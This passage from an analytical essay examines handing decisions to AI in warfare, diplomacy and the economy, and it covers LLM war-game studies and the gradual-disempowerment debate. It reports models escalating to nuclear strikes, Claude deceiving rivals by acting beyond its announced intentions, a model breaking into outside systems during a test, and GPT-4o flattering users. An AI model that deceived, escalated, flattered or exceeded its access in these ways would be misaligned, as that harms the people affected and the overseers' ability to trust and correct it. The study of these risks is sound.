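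Oversight also needs staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that tests weapons by two-thirds while raising the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Congress may change these requests, but they are stronger support for the claim that oversight lags behind delegation than most evidence from business, because one institution sets both budgets. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026.

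### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what an armed force delegates. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon asked in January 2026 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

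On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

The government's argument has some force. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system it depends on. A commander would also lose control if a company's decision disabled targeting software during a battle. But a contract can restrict how software is used without letting the company shut it off remotely. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough for them, and a model's reliability does not depend on who has the authority to use it.

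The government made the designation under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one law, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other. The majority found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case.

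Neither case was about whether a language model can choose targets reliably. But if the appeals ruling stands, other suppliers will have less reason to insist on their own limits, and the Pentagon and Congress will mostly decide what limits apply.

### International talks and the Shenzhen understanding

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for over a decade, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations, but its resolutions are not binding. By mid-2026 there was no treaty, partly because governments disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

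The United States and China have reached a bilateral understanding, but its content is vague. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

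The first version would require a person to take part in the decision about the truck, while the second might allow a general to start a campaign in which software picks every target.

Voice of America reported that Trump and Xi's agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that China, in its account, said AI should remain under human control, and that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of the meeting. That commitment is much narrower, but its wording is clear.

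Even a signed agreement would be hard to verify. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, though its operators make the final decision to attack. An inspector could not tell from the drone's hardware whether operators would keep making that decision in a war.

### Limits of place, target and time

Requiring a person to approve every shot would make some defences useless. An anti-ship missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second may appear over the horizon 27 kilometres away, leaving 90 seconds before it hits. If ten missiles arrive together and one sailor has to approve each interception, the sailor has nine seconds for each missile, or three if the missiles fly three times as fast.

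Navies have used automatic guns such as the American Phalanx since around 1980. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire on their own while a person supervises. The US Department of Defense exempts such weapons from senior review when they protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks.

These systems are automatic within narrow limits. They guard the space around one ship or base, fire at objects that move like incoming missiles, and operate when a commander expects an attack. Someone can also switch them off. The commander who switches one on can roughly predict what it will shoot at, so it is fair to ask the commander to justify that decision.

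Each limit works only under certain conditions. Patriot in 2003 had a defined area and a defined class of targets, but its definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The number of mistaken shots depends on

harmless objects in the area × chance of misreading each one × chance of firing on a misread object

An armed force can accept a higher chance of misidentifying a target with an automated gun on a ship in the open ocean than with a Patriot battery under a busy flight path. If it moves a system from the first setting to the second, it gives that system more authority, even if the software stays the same.

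A time limit also keeps the other limits meaningful. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the swarm would have to search about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, it would have had to search only about 20 square kilometres. The larger area is more likely to contain other vehicles, and the commander who approved the attack knows less about what is in it.

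The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from its operator. A jammed drone cannot contact its operator, so it should stop, but stopping gives up the advantage that autonomy was supposed to provide. It is unclear whether armed forces would accept that loss in a long war against an opponent whose drones keep attacking when jammed.

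Software that recommends targets usually lacks these limits. It can cover a whole country for months and propose buildings, vehicles or people as targets. The directive does not treat it as a weapon, because an officer makes the final choice. CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets on its own, but that would still exclude systems whose every proposal needs an officer's approval. For those systems, an armed force could limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour, or require fresh evidence from a second source when a record is more than a few months old. If the reports about outdated data are right, requiring fresh evidence might have prevented the strike on the Iranian school.

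## Diplomatic and crisis decisions

Diplomats cannot check what another government intends the way a military can use a second drone to check whether a truck carries missiles. They infer intentions from words and actions, and they know that the other side is doing the same with them.

Suppose a coastguard detains eleven foreign fishermen, and their country's foreign minister considers threatening to close her country's ports to the other country's ships unless the men are free by Friday. The threat works only if the other government believes it. If the men are still detained after Friday and she does nothing, that government will have less reason to believe her next threat. If she closes the ports, it may retaliate. Even if she withdraws the threat, she can't make other governments forget it.

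Ministers also learn slowly from such decisions. If the fishermen come home on Thursday, the minister cannot tell whether the threat freed them or the coastguard would have released them anyway. Serious crises are also rare. A ministry might take decades to face five, whereas a purchasing agent places thousands of orders a year, so its mistakes soon show up. Even if an AI adviser handled all five crises without a serious mistake, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

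A government may have a reason to make its delegation hard to reverse, because a threat is more believable when the person making it cannot back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A state could therefore gain bargaining power from the loss of control itself, unlike an office that delegates its purchasing for convenience.

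### What governments have handed over

An AI could draft a minister's note threatening another government, advise her whether to send it, negotiate terms with that government, or commit her country by issuing the threat without her approval. Only the power to commit is a formal decision right. But an AI negotiator could come close to having that power, because a government loses credibility when it disowns its negotiator's offer.

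Governments have mostly started by using AI to draft documents. The US State Department, for example, has an internal chatbot called StateChat that helps staff draft, translate and summarise documents. Armed forces have also explored using AI for advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict by July 2023. No government has announced that it lets AI negotiate for it or issue threats on its own. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

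Outside diplomacy, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama made a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement in September 2025 and said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders. A state agency had built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

So far Diella has much less authority than its title implies. In a later speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was only about to start building the new electronic procurement system. The agency says technology will support every stage of the process while people keep making the decisions.

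That support could still have a large effect on who wins a tender. Rama expects Diella to oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the way officials examine bids. If software writes a specification that only one firm's printers meet, the official who signs the award has little left to decide. The people who build and configure the software therefore still have influence over tenders, and they could exploit it. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. The suspicion concerns the agency, and nothing suggests that Diella rigged a tender.

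### Eight nations and five models

Researchers have no real crises handled by AI to study, so they have tested AI decisions in simulations. Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries, all run by the same language model, then repeated this with four other models. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could send messages to the others. The researchers did not mention a simulation in the prompts and told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences.

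The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x, and scored each action as

2^x − 4

De-escalation scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear attack, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a war broke out.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Even with no prior conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs it jumped by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without training in safety or in following instructions once explained a nuclear attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it," and launched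 such attacks in about 7% of its actions.

These models are long obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Because the study had no human players, it is also hard to know how much anyone would escalate under the same rules and with the same rival countries.

### Models and experts in the same war game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a game about a fictional US crisis with China near Taiwan. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game. In the first round, players set the rules for using a new autonomous weapon. Before the second, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan a response.

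GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models did not resemble the experts more closely. Experts who chose de-escalatory actions in the first round chose aggressive ones in the second 65% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

The models also responded oddly to instructions. The briefing normally listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with this list than without it. Ministers therefore can't assume that telling a model to avoid escalation will make its advice more cautious.

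The models had to write out each team's discussion, and the imaginary team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. Human advisers sometimes talk a leader out of a bad idea, but a leader who asks one of these models to simulate a debate among six advisers may get the same opinion from all of them.

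### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

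In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it crossed the tactical threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
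| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The models used deception without being told to. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. At the middle levels, where the first nuclear moves come, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 noticed the pattern but attributed it to poor self-control, apparently because it did not consider that Claude might be doing this on purpose.

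The models also treated any retreat as a loss of reputation. In a game against itself, Claude reasoned that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, but that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. No model in any game chose one of the eight concessions on offer, even a symbolic one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

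GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games and lost to every rival. With a deadline, it crossed that threshold in every game. In one of these games, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn, when Gemini had predicted further restraint. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only on disputes without a deadline would have thought it very cautious.

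### How far the rules explain the results

The games rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made a concession lost territory and gained nothing. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In a real crisis, both governments can benefit from avoiding a war, but Payne's scoring did not reward that outcome.

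A game could count toward the 95% figure without any detonation, because Payne's threshold includes every higher rung on the ladder, and two of those are threats against cities. The simulation also included random accidents that raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs, and these occurred in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

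Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got very different results with a different format. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose from a fixed list of options. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Recommendations to threaten nuclear use were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers.

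Part of the gap between the two studies comes from small chances adding up over many decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the rivalry that builds up over many turns.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines, but the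 study has no expert answers to compare with.

The models' belief that they are playing a game may also matter. A model tracking territory points against "State Beta" has good reason to think that nobody will die. But that belief could not fully explain how Mythos 5 behaved in the UK government's cybersecurity tests.

These studies therefore can't be used to estimate the probability that an AI system would start a war, and none of them covers the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that a model's advice can change when there is a deadline, when a different country is named, or when the model is asked the same question again, which is a serious fault in an adviser whether or not its advice leans towards war.

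### When advice becomes the decision

No state has given AI the final say over war, but control could still be lost. Rivera and colleagues argue that leaders may come to rely on AI advice and carry it out with little thought, which would give the system real authority.

Suppose the other government gives the foreign minister 40 minutes to respond to a counter-threat. An AI system has read 3,000 pages of cables and offers her three options, and she has no time to find a fourth. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of how much a fixed list can leave out. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which was not on the original list.

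Inconsistent advice also gives power to the person who queries the model. If the model recommends a threat one time in five, an official who wants that answer has a 67% chance of getting it at least once by asking five times. The minister then sees one confidently worded memo and doesn't know that the model also gave other answers.

Human advisers also leave out options and tell leaders what they want to hear. Ministries protect against this partly by having several departments that disagree. If the foreign, defence and intelligence staff all draft their papers with the same model, the minister may mistake three versions of one opinion for agreement among independent experts. She would be better protected if one team worked without the model.

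AI could also improve crisis decisions. Lamparth and colleagues point out that war games with human players are expensive and infrequent, and that models could test many more ways to deter an opponent or avoid an accidental escalation. Officials could run these tests months before a crisis, when they have time to check the results. Checking a model's output is much harder when they have only 40 minutes to respond to a threat.

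### Two governments, one model

Rival governments could rely on the same model, or on different models trained on much the same text. Suppose an accidental explosion damages a bridge on their border. Each government asks its AI system whether the explosion was an attack, and each system has a 10% chance of wrongly answering yes.

| | At least one government gets a false alarm | Both do |
|---|---|---|
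| The systems make independent errors | 19% | 1% |
| The systems make identical errors | 10% | 10% |

If two governments use the same AI model, the chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm falls by nearly half. But the chance that both wrongly believe they are under attack becomes ten times as high, and then neither can calm the other. Sharing a model is therefore more dangerous if one calm government can usually stop a crisis, and safer if a single false alarm is usually enough to start a war.

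The games in which Payne's models played against themselves are inconclusive. Two copies of Claude crossed the tactical nuclear threshold by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios differed, so the contrast may have little to do with the models. Pairing different models isn't automatically safer either, as GPT-5.2's misreading of Claude shows.

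A government that knew which AI model its rival used could also run that model to predict the rival's next move. This might reassure both sides, or show one of them how far it could push the other.

### The right to know why

Even good advice raises a problem if nobody can explain it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, which means that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether they are governed legitimately and with proper authority. Those in power must therefore be able to explain their decisions, and opaque computer systems may make this impossible. On this view, an Albanian firm that loses a tender has grounds for complaint if officials can't explain why the software ranked it fourth, even if the ranking was correct.

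Some philosophers don't accept the requirement. A government might have the right to rule even if ordinary people can't tell that it does, just as a bridge can be safe even if the drivers crossing it know no engineering. But drivers can rely on inspectors, whereas citizens have no equivalent if nobody, including the officials in charge, can find out why a system recommended a decision.

Secret diplomacy poses a harder objection, because it seems to fail the requirement even when no computers are involved. In 1962 President Kennedy helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the public did not learn of the promise for years. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) defends some secrecy of this kind, arguing that secrecy and transparency complement each other and that democratic governments have both qualified duties to be open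 and qualified permissions to act in secret.

One reply is that secrecy usually delays an explanation, whereas an opaque decision may have no explanation at all. Kennedy's advisers left 43 hours of recorded meetings, which historians have used to reconstruct why he acted as he did. A government can also keep a decision secret while publishing the rules for making it. Voters can know that only the foreign minister may issue a threat, and whether AI helps write her options, without seeing any diplomatic cables.

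Leaders also give false reasons and may not know their own motives, so the contrast with AI systems is less sharp than it looks. AI systems can also leave a long written record. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as the recordings of Kennedy's advisers contain. But such text may not reveal what produced a choice. GPT-5.2 described one of its nuclear campaigns as "controlled" and "strictly limited", which shows how it justified the strikes more clearly than why it launched them.

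Investigators could learn more from a model than from a president in one respect, because they can run the model again with one fact changed and see whether its advice changes. Anthropic did this with the runs in which its models attacked real systems. A foreign ministry could allow such reruns decades later, when the papers are no longer secret, but only if it had kept the exact version of the model and everything the model had read.

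## Whether gradual deployment keeps mistakes correctable

One manager at the sixty-person office can still decide in an afternoon to cancel the purchasing agent's card, though doing so becomes more disruptive each year as the people who knew the suppliers leave. If most firms, ministries and newspapers hand work to AI agents, no single step would revoke all the agents' access, and nobody would have the authority to revoke it.

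Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. The main argument against it is that gradual change gives people time to find and fix mistakes. AI developers use the same argument to defend iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in small steps so that failures appear while they are still small. Both sides expect many small steps but disagree about whether people will be able to reverse them.

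### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and firms also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. People easily overlook how much they benefit from this dependence because no society has existed without it. AI that could do most human work would remove this dependence.

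In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms supply coffee to ordinary people because those people can pay for it, and most can pay because other firms need their work. If AI takes over that work and nobody redistributes the income, firms will earn more by serving whoever has the money instead.

Governments need taxpayers in a similar way. If a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's work, a month-long general strike would cost it about $6.7 billion. If it later collects $150 billion, but only $10 billion of that from people's work, the same strike would cost it about $0.8 billion. Citizens could still vote, but would have lost most of their other means of pressure. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty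 of the elite and the army. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but that check disappears if machines do their work.

Harmful ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it has tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology spreading with far fewer believers by writing, recommending and repeating it.

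These examples suggest a tendency rather than a law. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People can therefore keep deliberate forms of control, such as voting, after the economic need for their work has ended. This holds at least for people whose relatives and neighbours still work, but nobody knows whether it would hold if almost no one worked.

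The process could look like success for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy while their share of influence shrinks. GDP rises, crime may fall, and elections continue, though politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. Both could happen even if every AI system followed its deployer's instructions.

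### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters can't count on the state to step in if markets stop serving them, because anyone with power, including people who want to weaken human influence, can use the links between business, culture and government. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. A firm that saves money by replacing its staff with AI has a reason to lobby against rules that would make it keep them, and the savings help pay for the lobbying.

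Some remedies only move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government restricts what AI systems may publish, it gains power over what voters read.

Owning shares in AI companies might protect people better than relying on the state, but it may only slow their loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families did, however, stay rich for generations.

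A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of these links. Say that each point of economic influence people lose costs them g points of political influence, and that each point of political influence lost costs them h further points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of one point then grows to

1 / (1 − g × h)

points in total. If g and h are both 0.5, the total is 1.3 points, which is hardly worse than the initial loss. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3 points. If their product reaches 1, the loss keeps growing until nothing is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that g and h are above zero, but they do not estimate either, and an irreversible slide requires high values.

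### The case for small steps

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared people would misuse the full version. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for a gradual transition, saying that developers cannot foresee in a laboratory everything users will do and that regulators cannot write good rules for a technology nobody has used. He accepted that deploying AI this way might one day become too dangerous to continue.

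Gradual deployment has kept at least small faults correctable. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users excessively. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

For gradual deployment to keep mistakes correctable in general, small failures have to resemble the large ones that would follow, and the developer has to fix each fault before taking the next step. If a fault takes seven months to surface and the developer releases a new model every two months, three newer models are already in use by then, perhaps all with the same fault.

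In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument that there will be enough time to correct mistakes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and industries have to reorganise. Electric power brought few productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. The program AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on the road.

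Making a product available is much faster than getting people to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

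Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely. Their argument allows for this because they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An agent that could negotiate any contract has little power if its login only lets it read a catalogue. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, mostly assume that capable systems will acquire power, so they try to give them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep such systems from acquiring power. Operators of nuclear reactors, for example, leave the fastest responses to narrow automatic tools but keep control of the plant as a whole.

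The case for gradual deployment also relies on resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as the capacity to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI in few hands and fails everywhere if it fails at one point. Resilience spreads defences across society, but governments have to fund it in advance. Otherwise, according to the Knight paper, they will end up taking harsher, less effective measures.

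The two sides disagree most directly about whether firms will keep needing people. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, leaving people the necessary but hard-to-describe work between tasks. Every process would then keep a human bottleneck, which he considers essential for staying in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make firms remove such bottlenecks, as the office did when it dropped the manager's approval click. Past technologies show that bottlenecks can last for decades, but most of those technologies could not do the work of the people who were the bottlenecks. A steady labour share of income as automation spread would be strong evidence for Narayanan, while a long fall would favour Kulveit and colleagues.

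### Resistance and reversal

People who lose influence may also fight back. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the calculation above, opposition would lower g and h. A government facing angry unemployed voters might restrict the firms that replaced them, in which case an economic loss would lead to a political gain.

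Such opposition has many precedents. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, but notes that the workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising.

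Predictions can change what happens. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction that AI will take control could instead prove false because it moves people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the breakthrough happens.

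He also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different labour laws, politics and AI rules, so they are likely to delegate at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in such differences, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that don't. But the differences also help people notice harm, since they can compare a place that delegated a task with one that did not.

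Kulveit and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance. They say it is not certain that humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Police equipped with AI might also predict protests and stop them early. But they think people can still intervene to prevent a loss of control, and they propose measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because the more profit a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it.

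Jedlička therefore goes too far when he writes that they do not reckon with opposing feedback. The disagreement is about whether that feedback stays strong. The screenwriters could strike because the studios still needed them, but a strike puts little pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' work. If people's work becomes less needed over time, resistance is most effective early, when the harm is still small and fewer people feel a need to resist.

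He shows that a smooth decline is only one of several possible paths, but not that resistance will succeed. He notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades, and warns against assuming that societies will correct this mistake because they survived earlier ones. He accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

### Correction against dependence

The dispute becomes easier to test if one compares two lengths of time. People can correct a delegation that has gone wrong if

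time to notice + explain + decide + unwind < time until dependence makes unwinding too costly

The right-hand side is a deadline, and it depends on how fast people reorganise their work around the agent. Imagine that the office's purchasing agent has a fault that will cost $32,000 if nobody corrects it. Returning the work to a person would cost $2,000 today, but that cost doubles every six months as staff leave and procedures change. After four doublings, or two years, going back costs as much as the fault itself. In general,

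deadline = doubling time × log₂(cost of the fault ÷ cost of unwinding today)

If the office takes seven months to notice the fault, two to explain it, one to decide and three to hire and train a buyer, it needs 13 months in total and meets the deadline. If the cost of unwinding doubles every three months instead, the deadline falls to 12 months and the office misses it.

A fault that costs twice as much extends the deadline for going back by only one doubling period. But dependence may level off. Once the last experienced buyer has left, there may be little more to lose, and the cost of going back could settle below the cost of the fault, in which case there would be no deadline.

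An AI model can become harder to withdraw as users get used to it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI easily withdrew an update that made the model flatter users, because they had had only a few days to get used to it. But when OpenAI replaced the 15-month-old model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days and did not retire it until February 2026. A chatbot holds few decision rights, and most users could switch without much trouble. A company that had rebuilt its accounts department around an agent would presumably find it harder to replace.

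Even deeply entrenched choices can sometimes be reversed. Jedlička cites railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as a standard example of a choice that becomes hard to undo. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. In 1886, after months of preparation, railway companies in the South moved one rail on over 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They had agreed on a date and a new width, and they still knew how to lay track. Office staff who had forgotten how to buy supplies would lack the equivalent skill if they had to take purchasing back from an AI agent.

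### Minutes, months and no clear moment

In the Flash Crash, an exchange paused trading within seconds, months before regulators published their main explanation. The pause worked because the exchange could stop the crash without first understanding it. Anyone who can safely pause an agent can likewise leave the explanation for later, which removes what may be the longest delay before the harm stops. A pause does not help if the agent runs a service people need every hour, such as a hospital pharmacy.

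Anthropic took about seven months to notice that a model had broken into outside systems during a test in January 2026. It could still change its testing rules afterwards, because no customer relied on that test and the deadline for changing them was a long way off. The delay mattered more to the people whose systems the model had entered, because someone can do damage with a stolen password within a day. Checking whether anyone depends on an agent therefore covers only part of the problem. A deployer also has to act before the harm becomes irreversible, which can happen long before anyone depends on the agent.

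In ordinary business, a seven-month delay would leave less room to correct mistakes. By then, more than half of the budget year would have passed, and often so would the time when a departing employee could have trained a successor.

Many harms have no identifiable moment of failure. German drivers paid higher petrol prices for years before economists found the pattern in station records. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to detect. If labour's share of national income fell by half a percentage point a year, but also varied by about one point for unrelated reasons, it would take six annual figures for the trend to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. By then the share would have fallen by 2.5 points.

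Five years is not hopelessly slow, but explaining the fall in labour's share would take longer, because trade, ageing and changes in tax law also affect it. Somebody would then have to decide what to do, and while an exchange can halt its own market, no institution is in charge of how much influence people have over the economy. Jedlička compares the problem to fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only when economies already relied on them.

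Better measurements would help with the first step. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that researchers often have no independent standard for judging how well an institution serves people. The measurements also have to start early, while little has been delegated, to provide a baseline for later years.

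The two sides of the inequality are also linked, because the loss of skills that brings the deadline closer also slows correction. People who have lost the skills that an agent has replaced take longer to notice its mistakes and to take the work back.

### Whether fast progress in 2026 has shortened the time

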